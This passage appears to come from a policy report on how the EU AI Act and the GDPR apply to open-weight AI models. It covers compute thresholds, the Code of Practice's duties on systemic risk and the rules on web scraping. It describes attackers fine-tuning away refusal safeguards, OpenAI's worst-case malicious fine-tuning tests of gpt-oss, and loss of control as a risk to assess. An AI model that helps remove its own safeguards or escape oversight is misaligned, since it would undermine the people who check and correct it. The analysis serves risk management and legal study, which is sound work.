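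The Commission had noticed both trends by 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can do both through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

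The two trends are reasons to change the threshold in opposite directions. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but also some very capable ones. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a tenfold increase would exempt the other 23, including all the open-weight models. A lower threshold would cover efficient models like DeepSeek-V3, but also university models that are far from the frontier.

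Compute is therefore a better test of who must contact the Commission than of which models are dangerous. The Act partly allows for this, since the provider of a weak model above the threshold can try to have it removed from the category, and the Commission can add a strong model below it. But both corrections depend on a shared way of measuring capability. The Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered a pool of experts to work on this, and JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds and one on a framework for categorising models. If the Commission adopted benchmarks and published the results for models on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, people could at least see how many the threshold misclassifies.

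### ESM3 and the limits of designation

A model that does not count as general-purpose cannot be classed as a systemic risk, even by designation. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this gap in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, while EvolutionaryScale offers the larger ones only through its own filtered service.

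Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and not based on experiments. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The paper gives a reason to examine ESM3 but does not show that the model is dangerous.

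Its legal argument is stronger. ESM3 generates proteins, not the language, images or video that the Commission's indicative test for a GPAI model requires. The guidelines also exclude models built only for narrow tasks, such as modelling physical systems. Yet Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the example inputs and outputs to consider when designating a model as a systemic risk. Lawmakers evidently had biology in mind, but under the Commission's reading a purely biological model is not a GPAI model, so it would not be considered for designation.

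The paper says that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the compute half of the GPAI test, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The small model would have needed more than 15 passes through those tokens to reach the 10^23 threshold. It is the version that anyone can download, and it probably fails both halves of the test.

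Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "significant generality" broadly enough to cover a wide range of tasks within biology, and then designate ESM3. It could also revise the guidelines without new legislation. Amending the Act to allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose would be the most reliable remedy, but also the slowest.

The broad reading has some support in Recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of self-supervised training as general. Taken literally, though, the recital would also cover large weather or music models, which the Commission has deliberately left out. A narrower amendment for models with dangerous biological capabilities would avoid this and spare ordinary scientific projects from duties designed for frontier language models.

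## Managing systemic risk when weights are public

Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its provider has four further duties, whatever the licence. The AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
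- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance.

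In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The models they gave as examples, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all closed. The chapter has no separate set of rules for open weights, though several of its provisions mention them.

### Writing the framework

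A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. The framework specifies capability tiers for the main risks, the safeguards needed at each tier and the people responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the signatory's models will reach the next tier.

The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Notification usually comes before the main training run. A consortium that notifies on 1 March must therefore approve its framework by 29 March, probably months before it has a model to test.

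An open project has to plan safeguards that it can put in place before publication, because nobody can monitor how copies are used on other people's machines. It therefore cannot copy all of a closed laboratory's framework, which may include a promise to watch user accounts for signs of weapons research once the model reaches a higher tier.

The Code also requires a clear division of responsibility, which an informal community may lack. The surest way to comply is to put one senior manager in charge of monitoring risk and keep that person out of research and product development. Volunteer projects often have no such separation, because the people who would have to argue against releasing the model are also the ones who most want to release it.

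### The four risks every signatory must assess

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting

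The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. Samwald and colleagues list "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of risk. The provider must therefore include the decision to publish weights in its assessment.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examine how open release changes these risks. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, jointly produced the framework. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of hardware and skill. They also warn that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to every product built on it, and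 that a fix works only where other developers choose to install it.

They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be a fair reading of the evidence, but a signatory of the EU Code must assess loss of control however it distributes the model.

### Testing the model an attacker could build

Under the Code, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. Outsiders attacking a closed model are mostly limited to prompts and the settings the company offers. With open weights, they can also train the model further, so the provider has to train and test harmful versions itself.

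The European Commission's guidelines suggest a limit to this duty. If an outsider's modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. The guidelines do not state the converse, but it seems to follow that the provider should anticipate modifications that use less compute, including the removal of safeguards, which is among the least compute-intensive.

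The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Evaluators need enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The Commission has said it will take into account that the market for these evaluations is immature.

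After release, the project must also give independent evaluators free access to the model. The Code accepts publishing the weights as one way to do this, which gives open projects an advantage. But evaluators may find a dangerous ability only after the weights are public, so their work cannot replace testing before release.

### Deciding whether to publish

A signatory may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. To decide, it compares the model with its risk tiers and adds a safety margin, which must account for the chance that someone will bypass or disable the safeguards. If the risks are too high, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

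An open project can take the files off its own page, ask other hosts to do the same and warn users, but it cannot delete the remaining copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively than closed developers do. Open-weight models lack the access controls that reduce some of the risk from closed models.

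The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider plans to release the model. The possible safeguards it lists need to be assessed rather differently once the weights are public.

| Safeguard in the Code | Effect after the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Lasts, unless somebody teaches the model the missing material |
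| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works on the provider's own service; other hosts decide for themselves |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Users can remove it |
| Giving access in stages | Works until the last stage |
| Offering safety tools to other developers | Helps those who want to use them |

The Code's examples of staged access include limiting a hosted version to vetted users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A project could begin by hosting the model for a small group, then admit more users, then let verified researchers download the weights, and finally publish them. The Centre for Future Generations also suggests sandboxed environments, where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the weights.

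Offering hosted access before publishing the weights lets the provider watch real use while it can still intervene. It shows much less about what people will do once they can retrain the model, and hosting costs money that a volunteer group may not have. It also doesn't postpone the legal duties. The Commission counts first access through a hosted service as placing the model on the market, so the full assessment has to be complete before hosted access begins.

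A systemic-risk model gets no open-source exemption under the AI Act, so its provider loses nothing under the Act by verifying users or choosing a narrower licence.

### Guarding weights that will soon be public

The Code requires even a project that plans to release its model publicly to protect the model against theft "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Otherwise, a leak could make the model public before the project has completed its assessment and decided whether to release it.

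Until the weights are public, the provider has to plan for both outside attackers and insiders. The Code describes a typical outside threat as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. The Code's measures include a register of every place that stores the weights, encryption, strict access controls and background checks on staff who could access them. Keeping the register would be laborious for a consortium that moves checkpoints between several supercomputing centres. Background checks would also be awkward if a consortium gives volunteers access to unreleased weights.

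Many public projects may be exempt from this part of the Code, which does not cover any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of "at least one model for which the parameters are publicly available for download". A university model that clearly trails Kimi K3.1 Pro would qualify for the exemption. The Code does not explain how to classify a model that is weaker overall but better in one area, such as biology.

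A project whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold can't safely publish checkpoints during training. Posting a checkpoint ends the duty to guard it, but it may also place the model on the market, so the project would have to finish its risk assessment first.

### The model report

The provider must give the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is and what would invalidate the justification. It also contains the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay.

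The provider has to update the report if its justification no longer holds, for instance because new tools or further training have made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months, though not if the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged. An open project may have to revise its report because of what someone outside the project did with the weights. If the provider then concludes that the risk has become unacceptable, withdrawing the model, which is the main remedy, no longer works.

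Small companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" get some relief:

- They may put less detail in the model report.
- One board member can oversee systemic risk instead of a committee.
- They can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and outside evaluation.

Providers that qualify for this relief must still test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable. A consortium of public universities may not qualify, as with the shorter domain list in the training summary.

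### Monitoring use and reporting incidents

Some of the monitoring methods in the Code depend on running the model, such as analysing logs of what users type. Others suit open projects:

- asking users for feedback and giving them a way to report incidents
- paying people who find flaws
- following public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of use
- supporting outside research and community tests

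A provider that also runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model there, but it learns little from this about people who downloaded the weights to avoid being watched.

If a provider learns that its model directly or indirectly led to serious harm, or has good reason to suspect so, a deadline applies.

| Harm | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
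| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that exposes personal data could arguably trigger the 15-day limit.

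All these periods start when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. OpenAI can search its own records after an attack, but an open project may learn of one months later from a newspaper and be unable to tell whether the attackers used its model or somebody's altered copy. Samwald and colleagues let the provider report what it can and record what it doesn't know. Signatories must still look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. A project that avoids looking would break that commitment even if it met every deadline.

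### Filtering the training data

If developers lose most control once they publish the weights, managing risk depends heavily on what they can build into the weights beforehand. Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

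The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for others. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without further review. In one version of the pipeline, a small language model then classified the flagged documents, and the researchers kept the harmless ones. This classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

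The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Attackers can typically undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has several limits:

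- If somebody supplies the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool, a filtered model can still use it. A second kind of safeguard helped against this, but no combination that the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.
- The test questions cover harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, as a stand-in for the real thing.
- By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/440 of the systemic-risk threshold. A much larger model might work out for itself what the filter removed.
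- The longest attack used only about 0.05% of the original training compute, so a determined group could afford to continue.

Filtering probably also works better for some risks than for others. Much of dangerous biology is specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out, but finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming skill, which every developer wants a model to have. Even for biology, a strict filter may make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The Code accounts for this by encouraging developers to reduce biological risk without unduly reducing medical usefulness.

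### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it made harmful versions of them and measured how capable these became (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions.

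The altered models remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability but did not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level.

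The design fits the Code well, since it assumes a skilled attacker and removes the safeguards before measuring anything. But OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and its advisory group judged them. The result also reflects only the methods available at the time. Attackers will find better training methods and tools, and the same weights will still be available.

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trailed closed models only narrowly on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

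The comparison with o3 was reassuring because o3 was below OpenAI's High risk threshold. OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. The same test on a model as capable as ChatGPT Agent could support withholding the weights.

Work from 2026 has focused more on how to decide than on new safeguards. Tse and colleagues propose weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope. They present this as a way to think through the trade-offs and do not claim to resolve them. Casper and colleagues believe that combining several safeguards could substantially reduce the risk, but they consider it unclear how effective each will be and see little incentive for companies to develop them.

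### Can a dangerous model ever be lawfully open?

Arguably, a sufficiently capable model cannot lawfully have public weights. Suppose a consortium finds that its model, without safeguards, could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so the consortium has to judge the risk as if the model had none. Under the Code, the consortium may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and it cannot rely on monitoring or withdrawing the model later. The only lawful choices would be to retrain the model without the dangerous ability or to keep the weights private.

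The opposing case is that the Act allows providers to publish the weights of systemic-risk models. Lawmakers withheld the open-source exemption from these models, which makes sense only if they expected some of them to be open, and they did not ban such releases. The Code repeatedly mentions public weights without forbidding them, and its standard for safeguards is that they be "appropriate" and proportionate to the risk. On this view, a provider can comply by testing the most harmful version of the model an attacker could plausibly make, releasing in stages, and showing that the model adds little to what people can already download.

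The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A model that exceeds the compute threshold may still be fit for release, and a worst-case test can show that it is safe enough. But if the test shows a serious danger, staged release only postpones the problem, and the restrictive reading seems hard to avoid unless the provider can rely on comparison with other open models.

Withholding a model may protect nobody if an equally capable one is already public. But every developer can use the same argument to justify releasing a slightly more capable model, and after ten such releases the public has a model that nobody would have released in one step.

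The Code only partly supports the comparison. A provider may skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or predate the chapter's publication in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider also needs enough information about the reference model that it could carry out the full assessment itself. A rival's weights alone may not provide enough, so a fully open model would be a better reference. A closed model would be a poor match for an open release, because the way a provider distributes a model is a source of risk.

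A ruling by the Court of Justice would settle the legal question, and a reasoned Commission decision on a particular model would at least show how the Commission reads the law. Either would need to address whether a provider must assume that users will remove every removable safeguard, and how far the provider may rely on dangers that already exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that British and American government bodies regard restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Agreed capability limits for each of the Code's four risks would supply much of that procedure.

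To answer the technical question, researchers would have to repeat the filtering study on a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP, give the model a search tool and let the attackers train for much longer. Independent teams could also take open models a year after release, build the most harmful versions they can under secure conditions, and compare the results with the developers' predictions. If the predictions were accurate, worst-case testing would be a sound basis for deciding whether to publish weights. If the later versions were regularly more dangerous than predicted, providers would need much wider safety margins, and fewer frontier models could have public weights.

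## Whether an open project may train on personal data from the web

A model can be unlawful if its developer had no right to collect the training text, even if it passes every safety test. Under the GDPR, a project needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 as soon as its crawler saves a page that mentions somebody. An open project that takes enough care can probably find one for ordinary personal data. Data about health, religion and other sensitive matters is harder to use lawfully. EU lawmakers are negotiating changes to the rules for both kinds of data.

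### Why consent does not work

Consent must be informed and specific, and people can withdraw it at any time. To rely on consent, the imaginary non-profit in Ghent that crawled 400,000 domains for its Heron model would have to find everyone mentioned on those sites, explain the project to them and wait for an answer. That includes people who wrote under nicknames and people who appear only in a news report or a neighbour's complaint.

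The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines also describe consent as most probably unavailable, because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect. Posting something on a public page is not consent to scraping, and neither is a website's failure to block crawlers with robots.txt.

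Private developers must therefore rely on legitimate interest. Public universities may not be able to use it, because Article 6 of the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on it for their official tasks. They can rely on a task in the public interest instead, if EU or national law gives them one. A consortium of universities and companies may need two legal bases for one training set, and the EDPB's scraping guidelines cover only the private members.

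### Legitimate interest in three steps

Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) explains how authorities should apply legitimate interest to AI models. A developer must show that it pursues a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to do so, and that people's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. It should assess all three before it starts and keep a record.

The interest has to be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. A general-purpose model is harder to describe because nobody knows yet what people will do with it, so the EDPB recommends that the developer state whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or outside use. For Heron, "to publish a model that anyone can study and use in Dutch, French and English" would probably be clear enough, but "to advance AI" is probably too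 vague.

In a footnote to its opinion, the EDPB lists copyright infringement among the things that may make an interest unlawful. A project that ignored publishers' opt-outs could therefore lose its legal basis for using the personal data as well.

To show necessity, the project has to explain why no less intrusive method would achieve its purpose. The EDPB considers processing personal data unnecessary if a model that involves no personal data would also achieve that purpose. The Ghent group could be asked why it did not train only on statutes, encyclopaedias and old books. It could answer that encyclopaedias contain a lot of personal data about living people, and that a model trained only on such texts would be poor at the everyday Dutch that people write to each other.

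It is less clear how good the alternative has to be. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB looks for an "equally effective" alternative, which favours anyone building a frontier model, since training on less data usually produces a weaker model. But its opinion also quotes an advocate general who argued in 2008 that an alternative need only perform adequately. By that standard, a university that wants to study how models learn might struggle to justify crawling most of the web.

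The EDPB is more worried about untargeted crawling than about the amount of text, which is not an objection in itself. In untargeted crawling, the software follows every link it finds and the developer has little idea what it is collecting. Narrower collection criteria may be crucial for showing necessity. The Ghent group chose its types of website in advance, which helps. A project that downloads a Common Crawl snapshot has to narrow the data afterwards by filtering.

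### Weighing the interests

The last step is the balancing test, which weighs the developer's interests against people's interest in controlling what happens to their data. The EDPB also mentions a chilling effect, since people may censor themselves if they expect their posts to be used to train a model, and someone could use a model connected to a search tool to identify an anonymous writer. These concerns weigh more when the data is private or about children, or when the crawl is very large. They also weigh more because developers cannot easily delete data from a trained model.

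Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. They can expect scraping if a platform is open to everyone, does not ban scraping and tells its users that it may happen, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data.

A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but the EDPB distinguishes these from measures the GDPR already requires. Deleting data that a project should never have collected therefore counts for little. Letting people opt out before the crawl begins, without having to give reasons, counts for more, as does removing duplicate passages so that the model memorises less.

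The guidelines include an example of a text model that would generally pass. The table compares the conditions in that example with what a project that publishes weights can do.

| Condition in the EDPB's example | Can the project meet it? |
|---|---|
| Use only freely accessible sources | Yes |
| Use only content that people have manifestly made public themselves | Hardly, because news sites and forums are full of text about other people |
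| Leave out copyrighted works whose owners object to mining | Mostly, if the opt-outs are machine-readable |
| Limit memorisation | Partly, through work done before release |
| Restrict problematic output by technical or contractual means | Poorly, because users can remove filters, and broad licence restrictions may forfeit the AI Act exemption |
| Help people exercise their rights | Yes for the dataset, but with difficulty for copies of the model |
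| State the sources in a public privacy policy | Yes, and a fully open project can publish much more |

A project can miss some of these conditions and still rely on legitimate interest, since the EDPB offers the example as a clear case, not a minimum. In the EDPB's contrasting example, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest.

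The EDPB's example does not mention open release. In its June 2025 recommendations, CNIL, the French data protection authority, counts openness in a developer's favour because it allows scrutiny and reuse, but also against the developer because it creates a risk of unlawful uses and makes copies difficult to correct or withdraw. CNIL accepts that openness can help a project pass the balancing test if the project also takes measures to limit these risks.

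Like the broader case for openness, the favourable half is weaker for a company that keeps its training set secret, because people cannot find out whether their posts are in it.

### Notice to people who never gave their data

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally notify that person within a month. The notice covers who holds the data, where it came from, why the controller wants it, and what rights the person has.

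In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that AI developers may use the exception for impossibility or disproportionate effort only when they fully meet its requirements. Under the 2026 guidelines, the exception is mainly for archiving, research and statistics, and other controllers should not rely on it routinely. A controller must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. It does this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people included, the age of the data and any safeguards adopted.

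In one EDPB example, a developer collects posts from social media and forums going back 20 years. The data contains no direct identifiers, and the developer has no means of contacting the thousands or millions of people involved, so it may publish a general notice instead of notifying each person. In another example, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses, and has to write to all of them. Heron's crawl is much closer to the first example. The Ghent group also does not have to identify its anonymous forum users just to notify them.

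Even a controller that qualifies for the exception must publish the information. The EDPB expects a list of sources that is as complete as possible, and an explanation of which types of source it leaves out and why. It also considers it good practice to make the domains and page addresses searchable and to give the collection dates. This goes well beyond the AI Act's training summary, in which the Ghent group has to list only 1,000 of its 400,000 domains. The group already has the full list on its servers, so it could hardly claim that publishing it would be impossible.

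Three quarters of Heron's text comes from datasets made by others. The group is responsible for its own use of these datasets, and their makers are responsible for the original scraping. The EDPB recommends linking to the maker's website and briefly explaining how the maker collected the data. These guidelines don't cover groups that only build datasets for others to train on, but the GDPR still does.

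### Minimisation and the impact assessment

The controller has to decide what to leave out before it collects anything. The EDPB suggests excluding sites used mainly by minors and sites that by their nature contain financial or location data. During and after the crawl, software can look for text with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers, and developers can replace some real data with synthetic or pseudonymised text.

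The EDPB also tells controllers to exclude sites that oppose scraping through robots.txt, logins or CAPTCHAs. Copyright law gives developers a reason to respect these signals for protected works. Under the guidelines, the signals also matter for pages of personal data that are not under copyright.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A web crawl for AI training has most of the usual signs of high risk: very large scale, sensitive data, children among the people affected and a new technology. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult its data protection authority before processing starts.

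Volunteer groups are not exempt from the assessment, but they can reuse much of their work from the three-step test. Publishing the assessment helps, because the EDPB counts publication among the measures that protect people who received no individual notice. A project that decides it does not need an assessment should record why, since authorities may ask for the reasons.

### What research status changes

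The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research in several ways:

- Researchers may reuse data that somebody collected for another purpose.
- They may keep it for longer.
- They can claim the exception from individual notice more easily.
- National law may limit people's rights to access, correct or object to the data if those rights would seriously impair the research.

In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, particularly for data minimisation. Researchers have to pseudonymise the data, or use data that does not identify anyone, if they can still do the research that way. The article does not provide a legal basis, so a non-profit still has to pass the three-step test.

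The GDPR's broad notion of research easily covers the small models that EleutherAI trains to study memorisation, but it fits less well with a general assistant that anyone may build into a product, even if the assistant's makers also write papers about it. The makers could probably rely on the research rules for their experiments, but it would be safer to justify the data collection and public release without those rules.

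### Why sensitive data is the hardest obstacle

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data unless one of the article's exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A project whose crawl passes the three-step test for legitimate interest therefore also needs an Article 9 exception for any sensitive data in the crawl.

The available exceptions are poorly suited to training on web data. Explicit consent fails for the same reasons as ordinary consent. A project may use data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This covers a politician's posts about her party but not a forum thread about a colleague's depression. The research exception applies only if it has a basis in EU or national law.

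Filtering reduces the amount of sensitive personal data in a crawl but cannot remove all of it. Suppose Heron's crawl contains 800 million pages, 1% of them include sensitive information about an identifiable person, and a filter finds 95% of those. The filter would catch 7.6 million pages and miss 400,000.

Any sensitive data left in the dataset could bring all of it under the prohibition on processing such data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the entire set, even if only one item is sensitive. A strict application of this rule would prohibit nearly all web crawls.

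The Court addressed the same difficulty for search engines in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, an operator has to check a sensitive result after the person concerned asks for its removal, but does not have to check the whole web in advance.

### From search engines to language models

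The Higher Regional Court in Cologne extended that reasoning to AI training in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. In the balancing test, they gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included removing direct identifiers and letting users object or make their posts private beforehand. They considered that users who had written about their own health or politics in a public post had made that information public themselves. For people who appeared in somebody else's post, the judges drew on the search-engine case and held that the prohibition takes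 effect only once the person asks for removal.

An open project can cite the ruling, but it offers only limited support. The court decided in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Meta could also notify its users directly and give them a form for objecting, advantages that a project that crawls the web lacks. Another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application against Meta in August 2025 because it was not urgent, without settling whether the training was lawful.

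In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB accepts that the search-engine case can be relevant to scraping, but on stricter terms than the Cologne court. The controller must show that:

- its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this
- it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance how much sensitive data the crawl will include
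- it does what it can to stop that data from spreading

To meet that last condition, the controller has to act without waiting for requests. It must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test whether people can extract such data from the model, and filter the output. Whoever runs the model in a product must also monitor its output.

The resemblance to a search engine is debatable. Both gather pages without aiming at sensitive ones. But a search engine points to a page that exists elsewhere and can drop the link within a day, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to remove information from it. An open project also has more difficulty meeting the safeguards, because it cannot filter outputs on other people's computers. If its tests show that the model reveals somebody's diagnosis, publishing the weights would be hard to defend under these guidelines.

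### A year of negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to settle both questions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) summarises the two provisions. A new Article 88c would clarify when developers and users of AI may rely on legitimate interest, with safeguards including more transparency and an unconditional right to object. An addition to Article 9 would allow sensitive data to remain in AI training if the controller did not seek it out and took appropriate measures.

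The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called Article 88c unnecessary in the joint opinion they adopted on 11 February 2026. They were more open to an exception for sensitive data but wanted its scope clarified. The presidency of the Council of the EU later suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual processing", which the Council described as in line with the joint opinion.

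Some member states objected to the whole approach. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026) in March, Latvia argued that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. A compromise text of 15 April then rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final, but it lasted about five months.

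By September, when Ireland held the Council presidency, the article had returned as Article 88bis in a leaked draft. ETUCE, which represents education unions, urged member states to reject the draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October, the member states agreed a negotiating position that includes the new article, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

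Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb names Germany as a supporter. Both may be partly right, because Germany's objections reported in the press concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact study, not AI training.

Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far from agreement in early October. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has a position, which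 Rudl expects in February 2027.

### What the Council's text would change

The Council's position (ST 14756/26) contains no special rule for open-source projects. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the position's main provisions on personal data, and the table shows how they would affect a project that publishes its weights.

| Subject | Council position | Effect on an open project |
|---|---|---|
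| Legal basis | Developing and operating AI may rest on legitimate interest | Less argument over whether the basis is available at all |
| Objection | The existing right under Article 21 applies, along with safeguards | Little change; the Commission's unconditional right would have demanded more |
| Sensitive data | May remain incidentally in training data; the controller must delete what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | Easier to justify the crawl, but not necessarily the release |
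| Pseudonymised data | Not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it | Useful when receiving a dataset, much less so when publishing one |

The exception for sensitive data would suit closed models better. A company that finds a memorised diagnosis in its model can block it with an output filter and keep the weights private. An open project, by definition, gives its weights to third parties. If those weights contain a diagnosis that the project cannot remove, the project could not meet the exception's condition. How often this would happen depends on whether weights hold personal data.

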